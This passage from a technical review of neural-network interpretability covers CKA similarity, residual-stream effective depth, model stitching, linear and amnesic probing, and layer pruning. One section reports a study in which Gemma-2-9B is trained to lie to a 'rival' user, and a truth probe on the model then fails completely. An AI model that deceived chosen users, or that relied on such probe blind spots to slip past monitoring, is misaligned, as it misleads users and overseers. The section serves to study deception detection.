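CKA can also fall sharply when nothing relevant has changed. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) proves that as one of the $n$ points in a layer moves further in one direction, CKA between the original and altered layers tends towards a value of the order of $1/n$. Suppose network A receives 10,000 inputs and one typical point in its hidden layer moves very far along $x_2$. CKA between the old and new layers drops to about 0.0001, but the output stays the same for all 10,000 inputs because A's readout gives $x_2$ a weight of zero. In general, such a shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to the direction of movement. Moving a whole class of inputs away from another class has a similar effect on CKA, even if the same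 linear classifier still separates the classes equally well.

Davari and colleagues also developed an optimisation procedure that raises or lowers CKA with little change in a network's behaviour. CKA's sensitivity to outliers had already affected a published finding that very wide or deep networks contain large blocks of near-identical late layers. Later work, which Davari and colleagues cite, traced these blocks to a few dominant data points.

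These criticisms date from 2021 and 2022, and later benchmarks have neither refuted them nor identified a general replacement for CKA. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures using six tests on image, language and graph networks. One test checks whether similarity tracks differences in predictions, and another checks whether it separates networks that learned from true labels from those that memorised random ones. No measure performed best overall. CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs, while Procrustes was consistently in the top half.

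Even in language, the results for CKA depended on the test. Among BERT models trained on film reviews, CKA had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in predicted probabilities but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. ReSi used only the last hidden layer, except in a test of whether similarity falls with the distance between layers, so it gives little guidance about the middle layers. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tested newer measures on ReSi and a second benchmark, also describes performance as "very task-dependent".

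The score depends on how researchers compute it. Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024), in *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, found 12 variants of CKA in five code packages that gave widely different scores for the same data. Part of the difference comes from corrections for small samples, since the usual estimator inflates similarity when there are few inputs, as Gröger and colleagues also note. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, show that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased, and propose a related distance that has an unbiased estimator. But a better estimate would not distinguish network C from network A, because the information that distinguishes them is not in the activations.

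### Why neighbouring layers of a residual network look alike

In a residual network, the states after layers 15 and 16 have fifteen updates in common and differ by one, so they will look alike unless the sixteenth is very large. Suppose that all updates are equally large and varied, that each is uncorrelated with all the others, and that the stream starts empty. The covariance of the state after $i$ layers is then $i$ times that of one update. For $i < j$, the part that states $i$ and $j$ share is just state $i$, which gives

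$$\mathrm{CKA}(h_i, h_j) = \frac{i^2}{i \cdot j} = \frac{i}{j}.$$

Layers 15 and 16 score $15/16 \approx 0.94$, even though layer 16 adds something entirely new. Layers 1 and 2 score only 0.5, because the second update is as large as everything before it. The deeper the layer, the less an update of the same size lowers the score.

Kornblith and colleagues saw the effect of this addition in a 62-layer residual network for images. The activations after each addition resembled one another, but those inside the blocks, before the addition, did not, so the similarity came from the running sum rather than from what the blocks computed. *No Free Efficiency* (2026) notes that a high CKA between two layers shows that their geometry is similar, but not that the later layer merely copies the earlier one. For example, a layer that rotated the entire state would change every coordinate and still score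 exactly 1.

### D_eff and its reference value

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use this calculation to interpret a summary of similarity across a whole model. They call the summary effective depth, or $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$. To compute it, they average the CKA between states a given number of layers apart, and then combine these averages, weighting each distance by how many pairs of layers it has. For a model with $L$ layers, this comes to

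$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\mathrm{CKA}(h_i, h_j)}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1 divided by the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. It is 1 if all the states have the same geometry and $L$ if every pair of different layers has a CKA of 0.

A reader who learns that a 32-layer model has a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of 1.5 may conclude that the model wastes most of its layers. The reference value shows why this doesn't follow. With uncorrelated updates, CKA is $i/j$. For a given $j$, the scores with all earlier layers add up to $(1 + 2 + \dots + (j-1))/j = (j-1)/2$, and summing over $j$ gives $L(L-1)/4$. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the $L$ comparisons of a layer with itself gives $L(L+1)/2$. Therefore

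$$D_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2} = \frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

This reference value is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.97 for 64, and it never reaches 2. Even a network whose layers repeat nothing from one another would have a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ below 2, so the informative measure is how far a model's $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is from the reference value.

Gahtan and colleagues measured sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging each layer's state over the tokens in each passage. Fifteen of the models fell below the reference, so their states were more alike than uncorrelated updates would make them.

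| Models | Layers | $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | Shortfall from $2L/(L+1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (five sizes) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% |
| OLMo-2 (three sizes) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% |
| Pythia (five sizes) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | −18% (above it) |

Gemma seems to be the exception because of a few extreme activations. Many language models develop very large vectors at the first token position, and these can dominate an average over tokens. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging put Gemma 34% below the reference, and all sixteen models were then below it. The same correction increased Llama's shortfall from 24% to 41%. The sign of the result is therefore robust, but differences between individual models depend heavily on the averaging method.

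The reference assumes equal, uncorrelated updates and an empty initial stream, and any of these assumptions could cause the shortfall. Gahtan and colleagues relaxed them in turn. All sixteen models still fell below a reference that used their measured update sizes, and below one that also included the embedding. When they added the measured similarity between updates, all sixteen were above the new reference. Correlated updates are therefore enough to account for the shortfall. The new reference predicts states even more alike than the real ones, because it is calculated from average similarities, which lose some of the variety in the updates.

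Layers with correlated updates can still all be necessary. For example, two layers that strengthen the same signal will have correlated updates, but the output may depend on both. Gahtan and colleagues warn against taking a low $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ to mean that some layers are unused. They also found that changes in $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ were a poor guide to which layers could be removed from a model, which has to be tested by removing them.

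Untrained versions of nine of the models, with random weights, had ratios $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ within 0.018 of the trained ones. Gahtan and colleagues take this as evidence that the architecture sets the overall scale. An untrained network has no learned division of labour between its layers, so this is another reason not to interpret the value as a count of layers in use. Dividing by $L$ makes the trained and untrained models look more alike than they are. For the 2-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ratios of 0.045 and 0.063 correspond to a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ of 1.08 after training and about 1.5 before, a considerable difference when the reference is 1.92. Training does affect the geometry, but in no consistent direction, since it lowered the value in the Qwen models and raised it in Llama.

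Dividing by $L$ causes a similar problem when the researchers compare $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ with ability. Across the five Qwen models, a lower $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ went with a higher score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.90). But the largest model also has the most layers, which lowers its ratio, and its undivided $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the highest of the five. Gahtan and colleagues do not treat the measure as a capability score.

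### Model stitching

Model stitching brings in what similarity scores leave out, namely the layers that read the activations. Researchers take the first $i$ layers of one network, $f$, and the layers after the $j$th of another, $g$, and join them with a trained map $T$:

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big).$$

Training changes only $T$ and leaves the weights of $f$ and $g$ fixed. $T$ is usually an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant), so that it can translate between the two networks without doing much computation itself. If the combined network performs well, the back of $g$ can use the information from the front of $f$ once $T$ has translated it.

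Stitching handles A and B correctly. An identity map from A's hidden layer into B's readout already produces $x_1$, so the stretch that lowered CKA to 0.71 makes no difference. For A and C, the result depends on the target used to train $T$. If the target is the correct answer, $x_1$, $T$ can swap the two coordinates so that C's readout returns $x_1$. The stitched network then solves a task that C fails completely, because $T$ has made the correction. If the target is C's own output, $T$ can leave the coordinates alone, and the stitched network returns $x_2$. Both fits are perfect, which shows that A's hidden layer contains what C's readout needs, but not that A and C do the same thing.

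Because the front network passes on its whole state, a success at layer 15 also can't show whether that layer's own update was necessary.

More seriously, stitching can rate two networks as similar when they rely on different cues. Suppose the front network keeps only $x_1$, the back network reads only $x_2$, and the two inputs are equal in all the data. A map that moves $x_1$ into the place of $x_2$ then reproduces the back network's output perfectly. Smith and colleagues found this problem in image classifiers, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) cite and reproduce their result in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They trained one network on ordinary photographs in ten classes and another on the same photographs with an added pixel whose colour gave away the class. The second network did little better than chance without the pixel, but standard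 stitching still gave the two networks high similarity scores in the deeper layers.

Their remedy, first released in 2025, makes use of inputs that the front network cannot tell apart. In the toy case, these are inputs with the same $x_1$ but different $x_2$. The back network on its own responds to the change in $x_2$, but the stitched network can't, because its front has discarded $x_2$. With images, the procedure has four steps:

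1. Start from random noise and adjust it until the front network represents it almost exactly as it represents a given training image.
2. Repeat this for every training image.
3. Train the map on these synthetic images, using the back network's own response to each of them as the target.
4. Test the stitched network on normal images.

If the front network uses only the coloured pixel, the synthetic images need only match that pixel. They then contain nothing useful to the back network, which detects animals and vehicles, so the map cannot learn a useful translation. In the experiments, similarity between the pixel-reliant network and the ordinary one fell to chance. Two ordinary networks that differed only in their random seeds remained much more similar. The method also mostly stopped the map from using coloured pixels that were absent from both networks' training data.

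Under standard stitching, ordinary networks had appeared similar to ones trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause errors. But invariance-aware stitching showed clear differences between the two kinds, and pairs of resistant networks had the highest similarity.

The correction works only if the map's target comes from the back network. If the map learns from the true labels instead, its training doesn't reflect what the back network uses or ignores, and the problem remains. Possible targets include the back network's final predictions and its activations at the join, but no single choice worked best for every architecture. Matching the predictions, for example, often gave higher similarity in transformers but made it easier for the map to use cues that neither network had used. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They had no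 independent measure of true functional similarity, so they judged the method by cases where they already expected a particular answer.

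## What linear probes show about a layer

CKA and stitching compare whole layers, so they don't show whether a layer contains a particular property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe. If the probe succeeds, the property can be decoded from that layer, but the network may not use it, although many papers have inferred that it does. The probe may also have found something other than the property its label names.

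### How to probe a network

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. Two groups working on language proposed it independently in the same year. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the network's weights.
2. Run labelled examples through the network and store the activations $h_l$ at each layer.
3. For each layer, train a separate linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(W_l h_l + b_l)$, to predict the label. Training changes only $W_l$ and $b_l$.
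4. Measure each classifier's accuracy on held-out examples.
5. Plot accuracy against depth.

Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, a residual network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. A probe on the raw pixels got 99% of held-out images wrong. The error fell at almost every residual block, from 94% after the first to 77% after the eighth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. Training penalises errors only at the final output, so the improvement in the earlier layers is a by-product.

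A probe can be accurate at a layer for reasons other than what the network has learned. On images of handwritten digits, probes on a network with random weights cut the error from 8% to 2%, because even random layers can make the digits easier to separate. A probe can also have so many inputs that it fits the training labels by chance. One layer of another network that Alain and Bengio tested has more than 400,000 activations per image, so they gave each probe only 1,000 of them, picked at random. Testing on held-out examples reveals this overfitting, unless what the probe memorised recurs in the test data.

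### Control tasks and selectivity

Part-of-speech tagging shows how that happens. Many English words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that can identify each word from the layer's activations can memorize which tag goes with which word. It will then do well on new sentences, because they contain mostly the same words.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure how well a probe can learn a task on its own. Its control task randomly gives each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence. The network can't have encoded these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

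They tested ELMo, an early language model with two recurrent layers, and compared a linear probe with an MLP probe, which has its own hidden layer. They also tested an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
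| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The MLP probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The comparison between layers is a bigger problem for the usual plot of accuracy by depth, because accuracy is slightly higher for the first layer but selectivity is 5.4 points higher for the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes there rely on it more. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

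*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the control task because it gives each word only one tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English. The best solution to the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the task is a poor match for the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This total includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so memorising a long list increases it.

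Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control by 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so position alone doesn't explain their success. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

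### Properties that the task does not need

A selective probe shows that the information is in the activations, but not that the network depends on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this with networks trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, the researchers kept only pairs with both sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help to distinguish the answers. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses.

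In one recurrent network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% when the same network had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Results were similar when probing for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The sorting was imperfect, since its rules agreed with the probing data's labels for only 88–89% of sentences, but a few missorted examples are unlikely to explain such a close match.

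Most of the information about tense came from word vectors pretrained on other text. With random initial word vectors, accuracy fell to about 63%, again with almost no difference between the two kinds of training data. Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial task, checking whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter *c* into half of the strings at random, and probes detected it well above chance although it was noise. Networks with smaller hidden layers retained less of this irrelevant information.

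### Amnesic probing

A network may use a property even if its task doesn't require it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed testing for this by removing the property and measuring how the network's behaviour changes. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from BERT's last-layer activations, then projected out the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until a new classifier did at most a point better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the edited activations to BERT's word-prediction step.

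Removing anything from a vector may do damage, so the test also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. In this version of the test, BERT could see the word it had to predict, and its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Word prediction after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
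| Part of speech, fine | 89.5 | 13.2 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes detected phrase boundaries easily, but removing the boundary information did not lower word-prediction accuracy at all. Probe accuracy was lowest for grammatical relations, yet removing that information lowered word-prediction accuracy the most. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the size of this drop (p = 0.87), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

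Some of the large drops turned out to be unreliable. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties and found that removing random directions did more damage than removing grammatical relations or fine parts of speech. To remove fine parts of speech, the repeated projections had taken out 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, so little information could survive whichever directions were chosen.

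Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two more precise methods, which remove about one direction per label. When they removed fine-grained parts of speech, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 65.4% with one method and 71.0% with the other, while removing 45 random directions lowered it by at most 0.3 points. BERT's word prediction therefore depends on part of speech, but much less than it appeared to from the original 12.3%. They lacked the data to retest phrase boundaries. But removing too much tends to exaggerate damage, so it can't easily explain why Elazar and colleagues found none there.

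Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing coarse parts of speech did most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, but probes could read them accurately only towards the last layers. A plot of probe accuracy would thus have missed the importance of layer 3. (Whether the best layer to probe is also the best layer to steer is a separate question.)

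### Decoding and causal effect in recent models

Studies from 2026 find similar gaps in much larger models. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how four models represent category membership, such as Paris belonging to France. For each category, they estimated a direction in the activations by fitting a linear map from a member's state to the category's state at a later layer. To test decoding, they checked whether the correct category's direction best matched a member's state. To test steering, they might take the prompt "Paris is part of", subtract the France direction from the state of "Paris" at every layer and add the Germany direction. The intervention succeeded if the model then gave "Germany" a higher probability than "France".

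Each cell gives the share of successes in decoding, then in steering.

| Model | Locations | People | Organisations | Organisms | Research topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 | 0.53 / 0.12 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 | 0.62 / 0.19 |
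| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.58 / 0.12 |

Decoding worked in all four models. Steering was much weaker in Qwen3 14B, especially for people and organisms, and it mostly failed for research topics in every model. Chance does not explain either the decoding or the steering results. On Llama 3.1 8B, random directions of the same length steered successfully 0.14% of the time, compared with 56% for the estimated directions.

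Qwen3 14B may still use these categories. Sakata and colleagues included only facts that the models had already answered correctly, so something in Qwen3 14B's activations must lead to the right answer. The directions that decode the category may differ slightly from the ones that later layers respond to, or the edit may have been the wrong size. The way researchers find a direction also matters. On Llama 3.1 8B, directions from an ordinary linear classifier scored 0.55 for decoding and 0.35 for steering, while the fitted maps scored 0.75 and 0.56.

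A direction can also affect the output without giving useful control over it. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of thousands of medical exam questions ten times. Liu labelled a wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. A linear probe on the state at the end of the answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy. This is modest, since always guessing "other" would score 66.7%, and the probe's accuracy averaged only 62.3% across the two classes.

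Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors while the model answered. None of 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 test questions. In three conditions that Liu examined more closely, the vectors changed 38–56% of the answers but did not correct more than they spoiled. Removing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference, so the network's answers do seem to depend on this direction. Liu's explanation is that the direction overlaps with what the model needs to answer correctly, so adding the same vector for every question does harm as well as good. A small nonlinear network, which could adjust each state differently, raised accuracy by 2.8 points.

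Reading the state was more useful in practice than changing it. When the model declined the 40% of questions on which a related probe for correctness was least confident, its accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points to 72.3%.

### Which property the probe has found

A probe doesn't necessarily track the property that researchers name it after, although the probes discussed so far appeared to. In *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) probed a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A linear probe accurately predicted how much of the task remained ($R^2 = 0.95$, where 1 is perfect). The researchers then changed the instruction, for example from putting a pear on a plate to putting an apple there, but kept the images of the robot handling the pear. The probe's output hardly changed, apparently because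 it had estimated progress from the images alone, which works as long as the robot is doing what the instruction asks.

Bhardwaj and colleagues call this weak decodability, meaning that a probe works on data like its training data. Strong decodability requires the probe to keep working when someone changes the inputs the property depends on. Adding examples with swapped instructions produced a probe that responded to the instruction, but its $R^2$ fell to 0.33. Neither kind implies that the direction can steer the robot. When the researchers shifted the first layer's activations so that the original probe indicated 20% more progress, the readings of probes at later layers did not change and the robot did not skip ahead.

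The same problem can make a lie detector fail completely. Jayabahu (*The Truth Was Never Gone*, 2026) trained language models on a game in which the prompt contains a secret bit and a user asks for it. The model earns a reward for telling the truth to an ally and lying to a rival.

| User | Secret bit | Rewarded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

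Suppose a researcher trains a "truth probe" only on conversations with allies. The secret bit and the rewarded answer are the same in all of them, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. In conversations with rivals, the two are opposites, so a probe that tracks the rewarded answer will rank those conversations exactly backwards.

This happened in a version of Gemma-2-9B that lied to rivals in every test conversation. The probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on those with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score doesn't show that the model had stopped representing the truth. But that probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separating the labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may also just be detecting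 a copy of it. Jayabahu claims only that the bit is decodable, not that the model uses it.

Another difficulty is that when the probe is retrained for every condition, a difference in scores may come from the probes rather than the network. Jayabahu compared several prompts given to the same Llama model. A probe retrained on one of these prompts scored 0.080 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on a reference prompt and reused scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes scored perfectly with allies. The usual plot of accuracy by layer has the same weakness, since each layer gets its own probe.

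### Why middle layers often give better features

ResNet-50's accuracy rose almost to the last layer, but language models often do best at an earlier one. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested activations from every layer of several language models, including transformers and Mamba, which has a different architecture. It used them as features for 32 text tasks, including classification and grouping similar texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores gives intermediate layers some advantage, but probably not enough to explain the larger gaps.

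The two patterns are compatible. Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes that ResNet-50 was trained to predict, so those classes should be easy to read from its last layer. Language models are trained to predict words, and Skean and colleagues suggest that this can make the last layer so specialised that it is less suitable for other tasks.

The finding concerns how useful a layer's features are to someone outside the model. If layer 12 of a 24-layer model gives the best features for sorting texts by topic, an engineer can take the vector at layer 12 and skip the remaining layers. The model still uses those layers to predict the next word. They may make the topic harder to read while turning the state into a good prediction, and deleting them could ruin that prediction. The result also does not mean that the model depends on layer 12 more than on its neighbours.

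### What a probe establishes, and what a failed one means

A probe that succeeds on held-out data and passes suitable controls shows that a linear function of the layer's state recovers the property, or something that accompanied it in the data. It doesn't show that the layer produced the information. In a residual network the probe reads a state accumulated across layers, so a property that is decodable at layer 15 may have been present since layer 2. A rise in accuracy between layers 14 and 15 is better evidence about layer 15's update, but it suggests only that the update made the property easier for the probe to recover.

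Failure is harder to interpret, because a network may be able to use information that a linear probe can't detect, as the example of encrypted data showed. Elazar and colleagues write that the model cannot use the information if a probe does no better than chance, which is too strong for linear probes. In a simpler example, a layer holds two bits and the property is whether they differ. No linear classifier gets all four combinations right, but the next layer can compute the answer with a few neurons.

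Elazar and colleagues' own results show this too. With the input words visible to the model, they removed information about coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers until linear classifiers could no longer detect it there. Probes on later layers could still detect it, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points below normal. The information must have survived either in a form that linear classifiers miss or in the special marker tokens, which the researchers had not edited.

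A failed probe is more informative if the same method succeeds elsewhere in the network and more flexible probes also fail. Alain and Bengio report a useful failure in a 128-layer network they trained with a connection that bypassed the first half. The network learned its task, but they found no useful signal when they probed the bypassed layers. They could not have discovered this from the network's overall error.

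If removing a property from a layer doesn't change the output, that is evidence that the network doesn't use the property at that layer, but it may still use it elsewhere. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer, just before word prediction, made no difference. Word prediction got slightly worse when Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed this information from the middle layers, so BERT may have finished using it by the last layer.

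## Removing, resetting and reordering whole layers

Amnesic probing removes one property from a layer's activations. Cruder experiments remove the layer's whole update, reset its weights or move the layer to another position. In many residual networks, making one of these changes to a single layer hardly affects results on common tests, and several papers have concluded that much of a deep network is redundant. A 2026 study limits that conclusion because it found that deletions with little effect on a model's multiple-choice answers can badly damage its arithmetic.

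### Deleting layers from image networks

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016), Veit, Wilber and Belongie trained a plain chain of 15 layers and a residual network with 54 blocks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then deleted one layer or block at a time, without retraining. Deleting any layer of the plain network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, only deleting one of the few blocks that shrink the image made a noticeable difference, and the damage was modest.

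The difference arises partly because removing a layer from the chain gives the next layer a kind of input it never received in training, while the next layer in the residual network still receives the running sum, minus one term.

Veit and colleagues also proposed a broader explanation. Two residual blocks compute

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big),$$

so a signal can pass through each block or around it, and $n$ blocks offer $2^n$ paths. Deleting one block closes half of them. The researchers compared the network to an ensemble, a group of models that vote on the answer, because the error rose smoothly as they deleted more blocks or swapped more pairs. With ten blocks gone, only about one path in a thousand remained, but the error was still around 20%. The comparison is loose, since $f_2$ is nonlinear and acts on the sum $y_0 + f_1(y_0)$. The paths therefore don't make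 separate contributions that one could count like votes.

### Resetting layers to random weights

Deletion removes a layer's computation altogether. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, kept the layer but removed what it had learned, in two ways:

- Re-initialisation returns the layer's weights to the random values they had before training.
- Re-randomisation gives the layer new random values from the same distribution.

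They did not retrain the network after either reset. If performance hardly changed, they called the layer ambient, and otherwise critical.

In a small plain network trained on MNIST, re-randomising any one layer reduced accuracy to chance level. But when layers were re-initialised instead, only the first was critical, and any one of the others could return to its starting values with little effect.

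Neither set of random numbers contains anything learned from the data, but which set the layer received probably mattered because the other layers had trained alongside the original one. Suppose layer 2 starts by scrambling its input randomly and training barely changes the scrambling. Layer 3 can learn to decode that scrambling, but a new draw produces a different one, which layer 3 can't decode. The output then depends on layer 2's random values but hardly at all on how training changed them. This can't be the full explanation, because a layer's robustness was not clearly related to how far its weights had moved during training.

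In residual networks, blocks that tolerated re-initialisation also tolerated re-randomisation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the state carried around the block by the skip connection outweighs what the block adds. The critical layers were spread through these networks, and the first block of each stage, where the image changes size, behaved differently from the other blocks.

Whether a layer was ambient also depended on the task. Many blocks that small residual networks could do without on CIFAR-10 became critical on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Resetting all the ambient layers at once generally did serious damage, even though each could be reset alone with little effect. The researchers could sometimes reset about half of them if they chose carefully, for example by taking every other block. They also trained networks with these blocks frozen at their random values or left out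 from the start. The table gives error rates (%) for a 152-layer network.

| Task | Full network | One block reset (average) | Blocks frozen in training | Blocks left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

Resetting one block at a time makes the blocks look almost equally dispensable on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But leaving them all out lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by almost ten on ImageNet.

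### Pruning language models by block influence

Deleting layers to make a model smaller and faster is a form of pruning. Research on pruning language models grew quickly in 2024 and produced most of the evidence that their layers are redundant.

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, ranked layers by block influence, which measures how much a layer turns the state:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\lVert h_l\rVert\,\lVert h_{l+1}\rVert}\right].$$

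Men and colleagues scored each layer as one minus the cosine similarity between its input and output, averaged over the tokens of sample text. A score near 0 means that the layer barely changes the hidden state's direction. They deleted the lowest-scoring layers without retraining the network.

Removing 27% of Llama-2-7B in this way lowered its MMLU score only from 45.4 to 44.0. The model kept 86% of its average score across 13 benchmarks, but its score on XSum, which tests summary writing, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. A model with 13 billion parameters lost much less on XSum, falling from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues noted that generation suffers more than multiple choice and suspected that errors accumulate as the model writes.

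In a version of Llama-2-7B with its weights rounded to fewer bits, deleting nine of the 32 layers left MMLU accuracy at 43% but raised perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. The MMLU score alone would not have revealed this damage. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and 40.8 is equivalent to choosing among about 41 equally likely tokens.

The running sum also partly explains low block influence, as it did high CKA. Suppose again that the stream starts empty, all updates have the same length, and each is at right angles to everything before it. After $i$ updates, the cosine similarity between the state and the next one is $\sqrt{i/(i+1)}$, which exceeds 0.9 once $i$ reaches 5. *FoldGPT* (2024) reports similarities above 0.9 for most intermediate blocks of the models it tested, and takes this as a sign that these blocks play a minimal role. But blocks could produce similarities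 this high even if their updates were entirely new.

Block influence is still a useful guide to pruning. Men and colleagues found that deleting layers with higher scores tended to do more damage, and that choosing layers by this score worked better than the alternatives they tried. But the score measures how much a layer changes its input, and later layers may rely heavily on a small change.

### Removing the deeper layers

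In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed runs of consecutive layers. For each run length $n$, they found the run whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions, deleted it, and connected the remaining layers. They then "healed" the model by training it a little more on ordinary web text.

The best runs of consecutive layers to remove were usually deep in the network but did not include the last layer. As more layers were removed, MMLU accuracy stayed roughly level and then fell abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2 models, about 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models of the time.

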